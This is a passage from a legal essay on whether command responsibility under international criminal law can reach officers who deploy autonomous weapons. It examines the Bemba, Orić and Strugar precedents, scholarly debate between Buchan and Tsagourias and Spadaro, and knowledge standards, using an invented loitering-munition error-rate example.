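The ICC acts only where states do not genuinely investigate or prosecute, so any trial of a commander under the doctrine will usually take place in his own country's courts. Some countries have no matching law or adopted one only recently. Ukraine added one to its criminal code in October 2024, as it prepared to join the court. An Israeli commission of inquiry recommended in 2013 that Israel pass a law making commanders and civilian superiors liable for subordinates' offences. In the United States, the Uniform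 Code of Military Justice has no equivalent of Article 28. Prosecutors can charge an officer as a party to the crime if he encouraged or assisted it, or with dereliction of duty, an offence whose ordinary penalties are measured in months. Congress included a version of command responsibility in the law on military commissions, covering superiors who "knew, had reason to know, or should have known", but those commissions try only foreign enemy fighters.

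## Whether a weapon can be a commander's subordinate

In every trial from Yamashita to Bemba, the forces that the commander had failed to control were people. A loitering munition has no one aboard. To use command responsibility against the officer who launched it, a prosecutor must either persuade the court that the munition was her subordinate or find a guilty human under her command. Legal scholars disagree about whether a weapon can be a subordinate, and there is often no guilty human to find.

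### Soldier or tool

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon can be a commander's subordinate. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, which are programs that find and attack targets in computer networks. Their example is Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The plant's network had no connection to the internet, so the worm's operators could not reach it once it was inside. Buchan and Tsagourias turn to command responsibility because they think direct liability will often fail. A commander who releases such a weapon into a changing environment may neither intend nor know of the unlawful attack that follows.

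They argue that a soldier is a subordinate because, although he decides many things for himself, he does so inside an organised system of orders, training, supervision and correction that limits his independence. An autonomous weapon works inside the same system, they say, so its relationship to the commander "resembles and replicates" a soldier's. The difference is that commanders control soldiers through personal and institutional authority, and weapons through technology.

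Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that control over a tool differs in kind from control over people. Commanders withdraw, replace and restrict all their weapons, but this does not make a weapon such as a howitzer a subordinate. When authority is delegated to people, each person down the chain takes on responsibility along with power, and the person above keeps a duty to oversee. A weapon cannot take on an obligation, even if it can carry out a task. Military training also relies on soldiers' common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment helps to control soldiers where training fails.

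The wording of the treaties supports Spadaro's position. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control, and commentators read the "forces" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute as organised armed forces, groups and units. Spadaro also cites a study in which staff of the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. That perception may explain why people so readily compare autonomous weapons to soldiers, but it doesn't give the weapons a legal status.

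Comparing a weapon to a subordinate has some force, since an officer with a working abort switch may have more power over a munition than over a drunken platoon. But the dispute is over whether her failure to use that control, which nobody questions, can make her answerable for a crime that someone else committed.

### The Bemba indicators applied to a munition

The trial judges in Bemba listed ten signs of effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of them apply to autonomous weapons, while Spadaro calls them largely anthropocentric. The table applies each sign to the loitering munition.

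| Sign of effective control | Applied to the munition | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Official position and actual tasks | Describes the officer and reveals nothing about what she commands | Neutral |
| Power to order forces to fight | She enters a target category, an area and hours | Good |
| Ability to ensure that orders are followed | She can watch the video and abort while the radio link holds | Partial |
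| Power to reassign units or change the command structure | She can transfer the munition to another unit, like any equipment | Weak |
| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline, and to open investigations | She can replace it and have engineers examine it, but cannot promote or discipline it | Partial |
| Authority to send forces into combat and withdraw them at any moment | She can launch it; recall depends on the design | Partial |
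| Independent access to the means of war, such as weapons | The munition is one of those means | None |
| Control over finances | She may control the maintenance budget, but a munition has no pay to withhold | None |
| Capacity to represent the forces in negotiations | A munition has no interests to represent | None |
| Representing the ideology that subordinates share | A munition holds no beliefs | None |

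The seventh sign is a problem for Buchan and Tsagourias, because the judges listed weapons among the things a commander controls in order to wage war, separately from the forces she commands. The last three signs matter less than Spadaro implies, because the signs are evidence rather than requirements, and an ordinary brigade commander also does not negotiate for the army or embody an ideology.

The most important signs of a commander's control are the power to give orders, compliance with those orders, and the power to withdraw the subordinate. A munition can show these signs to the extent that its engineers gave it a radio link and a way to abort. Buchan and Tsagourias accept this, and say that control over a fast or unreachable weapon must be proved case by case. Their theory therefore works best for closely supervised weapons, whose commanders are also the easiest to charge directly.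 It is least certain for weapons like Stuxnet, which were the reason for turning to command responsibility.

### A weapon that acts outside its instructions

When soldiers disregard orders, a court may infer that their commander lacked effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias do not extend this inference to a weapon that acts differently from its instructions. They argue that the weapon is still executing the order and has processed information differently rather than refused to obey. On this view, the munition that hit the relay truck remained under command, because it was instructed to hit radars and had classified what it struck as a radar. A weapon that attacks an object of an authorised type also remains under command even if nobody named that object, although the degree of control may be debatable.

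They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon, one that pursues a goal outside the framework of command. The commander then has no effective control, so command responsibility cannot arise. This distinction is workable for weapons whose errors are mostly misclassifications, but it would be harder to draw for a system that learns in the field. It also gives a defendant a reason to claim that the weapon behind an embarrassing strike had gone rogue. A court would need technical records to test that claim.

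An officer could also choose a weapon she knows she cannot recall. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the duty to control continues after launch. If a cyber weapon is about to commit crimes, the commander must have it recoded or deactivated. If it is in a closed network beyond her reach, she may have to tell the enemy that it is there. Few commanders would do that willingly, but such a demanding duty might discourage them from releasing the weapon.

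### A duty to punish with nobody to punish

A superior's duty to punish or report culprits presupposes someone who can be punished. Effective control means the material ability to carry out a superior's duties, and an officer can never punish a weapon or send it for trial. Spadaro therefore concludes that the officer lacks effective control over the weapon and that the weapon was never a subordinate.

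Buchan and Tsagourias rely on the wording of Article 28, which requires commanders to "repress" crimes, where the earlier tribunals' statutes referred to punishing the perpetrators. The Bemba trial judges explained the word with verbs such as "subdue" and "restrain". A commander can do that to a weapon by having programmers patch the defect or by taking it out of service until they have. Spadaro objects that reprogramming or deactivation hardly serves any purpose of punishment. That seems too sweeping, since a weapon that is out of service cannot strike again, which is incapacitation of a sort. But deterrence and condemnation require someone who can understand them.

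Her larger conclusion is also open to doubt. The trial judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent *or* repress crimes *or* submit the matter to the authorities. An officer who can stop a weapon but not punish it arguably meets that definition. The duty to punish has no meaning when applied to a machine, but this alone does not prove that a machine can't be a subordinate.

Some legal systems punish entities that have no mind. American courts can fine a company for crimes its agents commit on its behalf. Spadaro points out that such penalties affect the managers and others with a stake in the company, and that Germany rejects corporate criminal liability. The ICC can try only natural persons.

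Treating repair as a form of repression has one practical merit, because a defective weapon stays defective after its commander moves to another post. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a new commander who learns of crimes committed under her predecessor must reassess, reprogram or retire the weapon. They admit that this goes against the case law, including the Hadžihasanović ruling. They also argue that if an officer plants a logic bomb, which is hidden code that runs under certain conditions, and his successor discovers that it will cause a crime, she must try to stop it.

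### Whether the criminal act is enough

The mental element is a more serious obstacle. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if someone intentionally directs the attack at them. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a machine might satisfy such a requirement. The statute defines knowledge partly as awareness that a circumstance exists, and a weapon can sense circumstances and calculate what its attack will do. That reading is broad enough to count a smoke alarm as aware of a fire. Spadaro objects that the mental element expresses a person's blameworthiness, which no machine has.

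Buchan and Tsagourias instead prefer the view that command responsibility requires only the criminal act (*actus reus*). If a weapon strikes a civilian network, the wrongful act has occurred, whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

Buchan and Tsagourias's most persuasive argument compares an autonomous weapon to a soldier who has an excuse. Many legal systems distinguish a justification, such as self-defence, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, such as mental illness, which leaves the act unlawful but spares the person who did it from liability. A commander is not liable when a subordinate kills in justified self-defence. But if she lets a mentally ill soldier kill civilians, scholars such as Chantal Meloni hold that his excuse does not protect her. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that a weapon's incapacity for guilt should not protect her either.

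Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional and depend on a particular person's situation, whereas a machine can never form the mental element. This is correct, but rarity alone doesn't explain why the rule should differ. A better reason is that an excused soldier may have satisfied every element of the crime. If his sergeant forces him at gunpoint to shoot a prisoner, he still intends to kill him, and the excuse removes only the blame, whereas the munition had no intent at all. The munition is more like a soldier too ill to form any intent, but that is a narrow basis for a rule about all autonomous weapons.

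Relying on the act alone creates a further problem. If a gunner honestly mistook the relay truck for a radar, his act would still count as the "underlying crime", and his colonel could be convicted of a crime of which the gunner was innocent.

Buchan and Tsagourias's other arguments are weaker. They note that a commander must intervene before a crime is complete, and that the doctrine covers unfinished offences. But an attempt also requires intent, and a duty to act early does not make the commander guilty if no crime follows. Finally, they argue that command responsibility punishes the commander's own neglect, so the subordinate's state of mind matters less. This argument is consistent, but the ICC has treated the doctrine as liability for the subordinates' crimes.

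### The Orić acquittal

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) dealt with the problem of a missing guilty subordinate in a case that did not involve autonomous weapons. Naser Orić commanded Bosnian Muslim forces in Srebrenica, where Serb detainees were beaten, some of them to death, between September 1992 and March 1993. In 2006 the trial judges convicted him of failing to prevent murder and cruel treatment and sentenced him to two years in prison.

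The ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Naser Orić* (2008) explains why the appeal judges acquitted him. The trial judges had found that Orić controlled the military police, but not that any of the men who carried out the beatings belonged to it. The only culpable subordinate they had identified was the military police commander, Atif Krdžić. They criticised him for staying away and not supervising the guards, but never established what form of criminal liability this amounted to. They had also asked whether Orić knew of the beatings, when they should have asked whether he knew or had reason to know of Krdžić's criminal conduct. The prosecution could not point to evidence that would prove either that Krdžić was criminally liable or that Orić knew or had reason to know of his criminal conduct. The appeal judges reversed the convictions, although they had "no doubt that grave crimes were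 committed" in Srebrenica.

The ICTY's full judgment (2008) requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the subordinate is criminally responsible. He need not be on trial, and Krdžić was not. The judges left open how precisely a prosecutor must identify guilty subordinates, but held that "their existence as such must be established". Buchan and Tsagourias cite that paragraph for the point that a commander need not know who the perpetrators were, but the paragraph undercuts their larger claim that the act alone is enough.

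The killers in Srebrenica were human, and the case against Orić failed because the court could not connect him to them through a guilty subordinate. Over the valley, there may be no human killer. The ICC is not bound by the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgments, but a court that followed Orić would have to acquit an officer whose only "subordinate" was the munition. That would help anyone who wants to claim that "the system chose". An army that takes soldiers out of target selection also removes the people whose guilt the prosecutor would need to prove.

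### An operator or programmer as the subordinate

The same judgment helps prosecutors in one respect. The appeal judges held that a superior's control can run through intermediaries, and that a subordinate's crime can take any form, including aiding and abetting. A technician who knowingly loads a target profile that matches ambulances may therefore be a guilty subordinate, as may an operator who sees a crowded market on his screen and deliberately lets the attack continue. A superior who knew and did nothing would then be liable under the existing doctrine, and the munition would count as an ordinary weapon.

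Spadaro accepts this route, though it is narrower for programmers. The prosecutor would have to show that the laws of war applied to the programmer's conduct, and that the conduct was connected with the armed conflict and caused the crime. Code that a contractor wrote in peacetime may meet none of these conditions. A brigade commander is also unlikely to have effective control over a contractor's staff.

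A superior also has no underlying crime to answer for if the operator made an innocent mistake. An operator who reasonably believed that the munition would attack only radars has committed no war crime. Spadaro thinks that the first malfunction of an autonomous weapon may well have this result. After that, both operator and superior are on notice. If they keep using the weapon and the operator has the mental element for a war crime, the superior can be liable for not preventing the crime. To avoid liability, she may have to suspend use of the weapon until it is fixed.

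This solution assumes that the warning reaches both of them. If the commander reads the report on the first strike and keeps it from the operator, he launches the next munition innocently, unaware of the defect. Command responsibility then fails because no subordinate is guilty. A prosecutor would have to charge her as a perpetrator instead, perhaps as one who used the operator as an instrument. The doctrine therefore gives a calculating commander a reason to keep her subordinates ignorant.

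The protection for honest mistakes long predates autonomous weapons. Heller (2023), who considers the accountability gap overstated, compares mistakes made with these weapons to human targeting mistakes. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, attributes the gap to the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible when they have little or no control over how the weapon selects targets. Heller's comparison is fair with respect to the rule itself, but a court can question a gunner about what he saw and why he fired, and may decide that he is lying. If software chose the target, no one may have looked at it before the strike, so the rule covers more deaths while the court has fewer witnesses to question.

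### When a programmer might count as a commander

If a weapon can be a subordinate, its programmer might be one of its commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias say this will almost never be true of programmers inside the military chain of command. These programmers keep the weapon working and its commander informed, but they do not decide when to deploy it, what to attack or when to withdraw it, so their influence over it does not amount to effective control.

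A programmer outside the chain of command could qualify as a commander in very exceptional circumstances. The programmer would have to control how the weapon operates by supplying the scenarios it follows, while the military commander decides when and where to use it and relies on the programming without question. Both would then have effective control, and each could be liable if the other elements of command responsibility were present. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers, the officials who authorise a weapon and lower-level programmers.

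Even this narrow category is hard to defend. A superior must be able to prevent crimes, and a programmer who cannot stop the weapon during the operation lacks that ability, even though his decisions may shape every strike. A civilian programmer would also come under the stricter knowledge test for civilian superiors, unless he was effectively acting as a military commander.

### Proposals to extend the doctrine

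Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the theory of command responsibility "will need to shift" as armies adopt autonomous systems. In a 2017 chapter that Spadaro discusses, Peter Margulies proposes reshaping the doctrine to cover some forms of machine criminality. Spadaro places Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, in the same group. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* credits Jain with a thorough survey of doctrines that could help, and points out that law has long dealt with people who direct others to do harm. That experience is useful, but most of it concerns people who act through other people, so the problem of the mindless subordinate remains.

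In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". They think no new treaty is needed, and fear that negotiations could weaken the existing ones. Commanders would have to "train" the software by having it tested and corrected, monitor it, and intervene when it errs. Discipline would fall on the humans responsible, since the software is neither sentient nor autonomous. Scharf and Bazzy also count developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, which goes well beyond Buchan and Tsagourias.

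The proposal encourages the right habits, but calling the software a subordinate adds little to a prosecution. If a blameworthy analyst approved the target, the analyst is the subordinate and the ordinary doctrine applies. If no human was blameworthy, the label doesn't supply the criminal responsibility that Orić requires. A procurement officer usually has no means of stopping a strike. The argument also would not transfer easily to autonomous weapons, because Scharf and Bazzy justify shifting discipline to humans on the ground that the software does not decide for itself. Article 22 of the Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. It may not apply to forms of liability, but a defendant would certainly invoke the principle behind it.

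James Kraska, an American scholar of military law, avoids the difficulty by widening the question to command *accountability*. As Spadaro describes his 2021 article, this includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. An army can relieve an officer of command without proving that a subordinate committed a crime. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes a similar case for administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms, which do not require criminal intent, though she acknowledges that they depend on officials' willingness to use them. These measures may end a career or correct a procedure, but the institution that launched the weapon is left to judge its own conduct.

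Legislators could instead create a separate offence. Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, proposes one called negligent deployment of autonomous weapon systems. It would apply to people responsible for design, deployment or operational control whose negligence causes unlawful harm or a substantial risk of it. The prosecutor would not need to prove that a subordinate, human or digital, was guilty.

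Spadaro doubts that extending command responsibility is necessary or useful, and her main objection is that it would be unfair. If commanders were liable even where no human subordinate had committed a crime, anyone in nominal control of a weapon could become guilty of whatever it did. That would violate the principle of no punishment without fault. She quotes Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, who calls it unjust to punish commanders for actions they "can neither predict nor punish". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate how these systems will behave. Spadaro would rather ensure that a human has enough control over each weapon to be directly responsible for it, so that command responsibility can apply to that person's superiors in the usual way.

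Defenders of wider liability can reply that the commander chose to use the weapon, and that the law requires only necessary and reasonable measures from her. She is at fault if she skipped the tests, ignored a warning or launched a weapon she could not supervise, even if she could not have predicted what it would hit. Buchan and Tsagourias would punish her for that neglect, not for committing the killings.

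The reply succeeds if the charge matches the officer's fault. It supports an offence like Vuletić's, with a lower sentence than murder and an acquittal for an officer who took every reasonable precaution, but it does not justify convicting a careless officer of murder because a machine killed someone. Germany's separate offence of negligent supervision is a partial model, but it still requires a subordinate's crime, so a legislature would have to drop that requirement for autonomous weapons. Each trial would then depend on what the officer could reasonably have found out about the weapon before she launched it.

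## What a commander should have known about an unpredictable system

Commanders usually learn of soldiers' crimes through specific reports, such as a complaint that a certain lieutenant beats prisoners, rather than through statistics on how many lieutenants do. With software the reverse is often true, and an officer may have a precise error rate on file without knowing what the weapon will do next. Even a court that accepted a weapon as a subordinate would have to decide what a commander can be taken to know from an error rate, and whether she may avoid learning it.

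### What a commander can find out

A commander's earliest evidence about a weapon comes from tests. According to *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, rigorous testing usually produces several assessments of how a system works and when it may fail, rather than a single score. A useful report would show how the weapon performs in dust, at dusk or in traffic. The commander can also ask which version of the software the engineers tested. Once the weapon is in use, she may receive live reports of the targets it has selected, and her staff can later compare its video with the wreckage.

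Live reports from a weapon can prove that its commander had actual knowledge of an attack. Buchan and Tsagourias imagine a cyber weapon that informs its commander of each target before attacking it. If it then attacks a civilian network, a court can reasonably infer that she knew the attack was coming. The inference fails if the reports are incomplete, unintelligible, or too large and complex to manage. The inference is also doubtful if the weapon attacks within nanoseconds of reporting, although a report that arrives too late to stop an attack still informs her that it took place. On this reasoning, a commander who receives more data than she can manage is about as well protected from a finding of actual knowledge as one who receives none.

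The commander may be unable to discover other things, however hard she looks. Nobody may be able to explain why the software chose a particular vehicle, or predict how it will behave in untested conditions. Some weapons may also change after testing. In a 2022 post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks describes a weapon that updates its target library from radar images while it loiters. An enemy's ruse could introduce errors into those updates, and objects altered to deceive the weapon could make it misclassify what its sensors detect. Jenks adds that other people build a tolerance for risk into the system before the commander receives it, and that it may not match hers. Armies may even want some unpredictability, because a predictable force is easier to counter.

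### An invented example: 300 attacks in a town

In an invented example, a colonel's brigade has loitering munitions that hunt pickup trucks with mounted machine guns. In open-country tests, 2% of the munitions' attacks hit a harmless vehicle. The colonel plans 300 attacks in a town, so at the tested rate she should expect 6 errors. After 60 attacks, her staff review the video and find 9 errors, or 15%, when she should have expected about one. If the true rate were still 2%, the chance of nine or more errors in 60 attacks would be about three in a million, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

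The software need not have malfunctioned. Suppose that the testers used equal numbers of armed and harmless pickups, and that the software attacked 98 of every 100 armed ones and 2 of every 100 harmless ones. Two of every 100 attacks were then errors, which is the 2% in the test report. In the town, plumbers and builders drive pickups loaded with pipes and ladders, and there are nine of these for every armed pickup. Among 1,000 pickups, the same software would attack 98 of the 100 armed ones and 18 of the 900 harmless ones, so between 15% and 16% of its attacks would be errors. Anyone who knew how the testers had arrived at 2%, and roughly what people in the town drive, could have worked this out with simple arithmetic.

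The table applies the knowledge tests to the munition's errors, leaving aside for now whether the errors were crimes. In the last column, the colonel switched off all reporting before the first launch.

| Test | Before launch | After the report of 9 errors | After 60 attacks with reporting off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | She knows only the tested rate | She knows of nine wrong attacks and can expect more | She knows of none |
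| "Had reason to know" | Probably not on notice | On notice | Probably not on notice, unless word reaches her another way |
| "Should have known" (2009 reading) | She should have asked whether the tests applied to a town | Yes | Yes, from the point at which monitoring would have revealed the problem |

Judged before launch, a 2% error rate may be lower than that of the colonel's gunners, and by itself it hardly signals a problem. But the report also states that the tests took place in open country. Buchan and Tsagourias write that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon where they have not tested it or cannot reliably predict how it will act. If commanders have an active duty to inquire, the colonel should have asked the testers a few questions, and the answers would have led her to expect an error rate near 15%.

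Once the commander has her staff's report, she can no longer plead ignorance. If she changes nothing, she should expect about 36 more errors in the remaining 240 attacks. Buchan and Tsagourias treat a weapon's earlier misidentification, whether in training or in the field, as information from which a commander should have known that more errors would follow.

With the reporting switched off, the tribunals' "had reason to know" test is probably not met, because no information reached the colonel. The "should have known" test does apply to her, but a court would have to decide when she should have known. If the errors came at a steady pace, a commander who was watching would have seen three in the first 20 attacks. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of three or more errors in 20 attacks would be below 1%, so a court could reasonably hold her to what she would have learned by about then.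 Proving the errors would be harder without the reports, since the prosecutor would have to reconstruct them from wrecks and witnesses. But people in the town could still alert her. Buchan and Tsagourias count press reports among the things that can alert a commander, and a single letter from the local hospital might satisfy even the tribunals' test.

### Knowing an error rate and knowing of a crime

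The colonel's figures measure how often the system makes errors, but Article 28 of the Rome Statute concerns knowledge of crimes. An attack on a plumber's truck is a war crime only if somebody had the required state of mind, and an error rate is not evidence of that.

What she knew also depends on whether a court considers the whole operation or each attack separately, and the knowledge tests do not settle which it should do. At a 2% error rate, the chance that 300 attacks will include at least one error is about 99.8%, so before the first launch she is practically certain that a munition will hit a harmless truck. A court considering the whole operation would therefore find that she was nearly certain of wrongful deaths. However, she would be about as certain of some such error before a long artillery campaign, and nobody would call the campaign criminal for that reason alone. If the court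 considered each attack separately, it would find that she expected to hit a lawful target, because even at the 15% rate she should believe that any single attack will probably hit an armed truck.

The closest precedent on knowledge of a risk concerns Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general. According to the ICTY (2008), his troops deliberately shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in December 1991, during an attack he had ordered on Srđ, the hill above it. His forces had already shelled the Old Town in operations earlier that autumn. The trial judges thought the risk of a repetition was not strong enough to put him on notice before the attack began. The ICTY appeal judges disagreed, holding that a commander's information need not show a strong risk, as long as it is alarming enough to justify further inquiry. They added a conviction for failing to prevent the shelling, according to the SENSE Center,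 an archive of the tribunal's work.

By that standard, 9 errors in 60 would certainly justify an inquiry. But Strugar had reason to fear that gunners would shell the Old Town on purpose, whereas the colonel has reason to fear that a munition will mistake a ladder for a gun. In Bemba, Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison did not think a generic risk of unspecified crimes was sufficient, and they would probably say the same of an error rate. The figures come closest to giving the colonel notice of a crime when the operators have seen them too. An operator who keeps launching despite knowing that about one attack in seven is hitting civilians may have a guilty state of mind, and a colonel who knows that the operator has read the report has some reason to suspect it.

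An error rate also means little until someone compares it with the alternatives. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, argues that a commander does not avoid blame by choosing a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise but less proven AI option. If the colonel's own gunners would have hit the wrong truck in 20% of attacks, grounding the munitions and sending the gunners would kill more civilians. She can use that comparison as a defence only if she knows the gunners' error rate, and she could also shrink the search area or call off the attacks. People may also have contributed to some of the munition's errors. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* notes that armed forces mostly combine people with machines rather than use a single automated system. An operator who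 drew the search area around a builders' yard contributed to what the software did there.

### Whether lack of expertise is an excuse

Many officers would struggle to work out the town's error rate from the test report, and the colonel might say that nobody taught her how. Buchan and Tsagourias reject this defence. They quote the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, which says that a wilful or negligent failure to understand such operations is "never justification for lack of knowledge". In their view, the "should have known" test assumes a commander who learns what her weapons can and cannot do, and who scrutinises their output instead of assuming it is reliable.

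They apply the same reasoning to updates. If a commander has new software that would help a weapon distinguish military from civilian networks but does not install it, she should have known that the old version was more likely to attack civilians. If she lets updates install automatically, she must exclude any that could make the weapon less able to comply with the law. She does not need to check every line of code or foresee every action. It is enough that she understands the weapon well enough to be confident that it will act lawfully, and that she can intervene if it does not.

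How much understanding that takes is open to dispute. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) sets out two possibilities. Courts could expect users to have an advanced understanding of how a system works, or they could judge users' knowledge by the effects to be expected in a particular operation. The paper cites *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) for the second view. The second approach is better. The colonel didn't need to understand how the software recognises a truck, but she did need to know what the 2% was a percentage of, which an officer who can plan an artillery barrage can learn.

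One objection to a duty to inquire is that inquiry cannot reveal what nobody can predict. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, argues that the freer a weapon is from human direction and supervision, the harder it is to prove that a commander knew or should have known what it would do. Justice in Conflict goes further and doubts that constructive knowledge, which the law imputes to someone who ought to have known, stays coherent when commanders neither control nor understand their systems. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of the laws of war without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should be criminally liable in such cases.

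This is plainly right for some failures. If the munition had attacked an ambulance because two sensors interacted in a way no engineer had ever seen, even the most diligent colonel would not have learned of the fault by asking. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that it may be unreasonable to expect a commander to foresee every situation a highly autonomous weapon will meet and every way it could process what it senses. They would also acquit a commander who inquired, assessed the answers reasonably and still reached the wrong conclusion.

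But they pair the concession with their rule that reasonable commanders do not deploy weapons they cannot reliably predict, and together these leave little room for the excuse. However, breaking that rule shows that a commander should have known how little she knew about what the weapon would do, which does not show that she should have known a crime was coming.

Coco leaves open how strictly courts will apply the "should have known" test. They might demand a high degree of foresight and technical understanding, or they might apply a flexible standard of what was reasonable given the system's unpredictability. He writes that legislators could choose to hold commanders responsible for every failure regardless of fault, but that it would be a stretch to read existing law that way.

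### Moving the standard from commanders to acquisition officials

Jenks and Roff would replace the existing test, which assumes that a commander stays aware of what her subordinates are doing, so that she can spot signs of a coming violation and respond. They argue that this test becomes "impossible for a commander to meet" when AI-enabled systems carry out various tasks across a mission. Their proposed standard of "reasonability" depends on two changes in how armies work.

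One proposed change, called acquisition accountability, would make the people who review a weapon and validate its compliance with the law answer for their own diligence. If an approved weapon then caused violations that were objectively foreseeable, those officials would be criminally liable and the commander would not. The other change is in training, which would have to cover both how to operate a system and the circumstances, environments and levels of risk in which it may be used. The training would also have to be widespread, because fellow officers cannot judge whether a commander acted reasonably unless they have learned the same things.

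In the invented example, the colonel could have met the existing test before launch by asking a few questions, and after 60 attacks by reading her own staff's report, so "impossible" is too strong. Only a failure that was new to everyone would have been impossible for her to foresee, and the test already acquits her in that case, because courts expect her to know only what a reasonable commander would have known. In his 2022 post, Jenks himself declined to abandon reasonable foreseeability. He imagined a commander whose pilot and AI platform each mistake a school for a command post, and who sends both out again knowing this. He wrote that her liability in both cases depends on what was reasonably foreseeable. He added that nobody is criminally liable for an unforeseeable first mistake by either, and that those who dislike that outcome for AI should explain why.

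The proposal would mainly change who stands trial. If the officials who approved the colonel's munition knew that it was going to towns and passed on only the 2% figure from open country, they are more to blame than she is for the first few errors. But excluding the commander altogether goes too far, because by the sixtieth attack she knows more about how the weapon behaves in that town than anyone in the acquisition office, and she can stop using it immediately. The training requirement also has a weakness, because if the standard depends on what fellow officers know, an army can keep it low by teaching them little.

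Commanders have begun to ask what standard applies to them. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published an essay about an officer who receives an AI-generated target recommendation at 2:47 a.m. An ally supplied the model, and the ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the officer has met, spent sixteen hours building the picture of the target. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal adviser. The essay objects that Australian commanders must answer for recommendations that they did not build or review and "cannot fully audit", while published Australian doctrine does not yet define the standard they must meet.

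The essay accepts that commanders are still held to the test of the reasonable commander, and ends by reminding officers that they can say no. It offers draft procedures that units could try in the meantime. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of its data, and the commander repeats each item before authorising the strike. Another attaches a warning to any recommendation from a model that has recently changed or whose training data is of unknown origin. After each strike, the unit would record the model, its confidence and the checks that people made.

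Even with these procedures, an officer could not audit the model in ninety seconds. A confidence of 0.94 might mean that 6 in 100 such recommendations are wrong, or it might mean very little if the model was trained on a different kind of terrain. The procedures would at least give the officer some basis for a reasonable decision. They would also warn the officer and create a record of the warning, which a prosecutor could later use to prove notice. A commander worried mainly about prosecution might therefore prefer a unit that had never adopted them.

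### Ignorance by design

Kwik argues in *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) that the law gives users of autonomous weapons an incentive to remain ignorant of the dangers these weapons pose to civilians. Modern AI behaves in unpredictable and unintuitive ways, which makes it easier for users to remain ignorant, even after a weapon has harmed civilians. Kwik models how a user's state of mind changes when he is notified of an incident and either investigates or does not. The duties of precaution and constant care require users to monitor the weapon and analyse its attacks, but a user who neglects to do so has a better chance of escaping criminal liability than one who complies.

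The colonel expected about one error in the first 60 attacks, so a single wrecked plumber's truck is consistent with the test report and need not alarm her. If she investigates, she may learn that the munition mistakes ladders for guns, and she will make every later launch with that knowledge. If she records the incident as the expected error, she still knows only that the weapon has a 2% error rate. This gives her an incentive not to investigate, which is strongest where the law requires actual knowledge or information in hand. A serious duty to inquire weakens that incentive because her failure to investigate then counts against her, provided that the prosecutor can show what an investigation would have found.

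Ignoring test reports is the form of deliberate ignorance that the law can most easily address. The Čelebići appeal judges held that information counts under the "had reason to know" test if it was available to the superior, even if he never read it. An unopened report in the colonel's inbox is therefore almost as damaging to her defence as one she has annotated. She could still argue that the report disclosed errors and not crimes, but not having read it would be no defence.

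Declining training is harder to classify. The "should have known" test clearly covers it, for the reasons Buchan and Tsagourias give, but under the tribunals' test the officer may have the right document and be unable to understand it. Additional Protocol I refers to information that "should have enabled" a superior to draw the conclusion, which suggests that a court should ask what a competent officer would have concluded from it. If the whole army is untrained, however, that standard is low. According to Justice in Conflict, Kwik recommends rigorous technical training so that commanders understand a system's actual limits and stop taking "generic" risks, where they have only a vague sense that harm is possible. Such training would also deprive them of the excuse that they didn't understand the system, which is a reason to make it compulsory.

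Wilful blindness covers some of what the other tests miss. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state legislation (text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Mens Rea*), treats a person as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. Under this test, it matters a great deal when the colonel switched off the reporting. If she did so before the first launch, with only the 2% figure in front of her, she may have suspected nothing in particular. If she did so after the third wrong truck, a court could readily infer that she suspected the truth and did not want it confirmed. Even then, her lawyer would point out that while another error somewhere in the town was highly probable, an error in any one attack was not.

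Whether the ICC would accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge is uncertain. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness and does not mention deliberate avoidance. In *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, Husak and Callender discuss this substitution in general and see a conflict with the principle of legality, under which courts may punish only what the law already forbids. Even if avoiding knowledge is as blameworthy as having it, a statute that punishes acting knowingly does not thereby forbid acting in wilful ignorance. The question matters less for military commanders under the 2009 reading of "should have known" than under Eboe-Osuji's narrower one, which requires something close to connivance.

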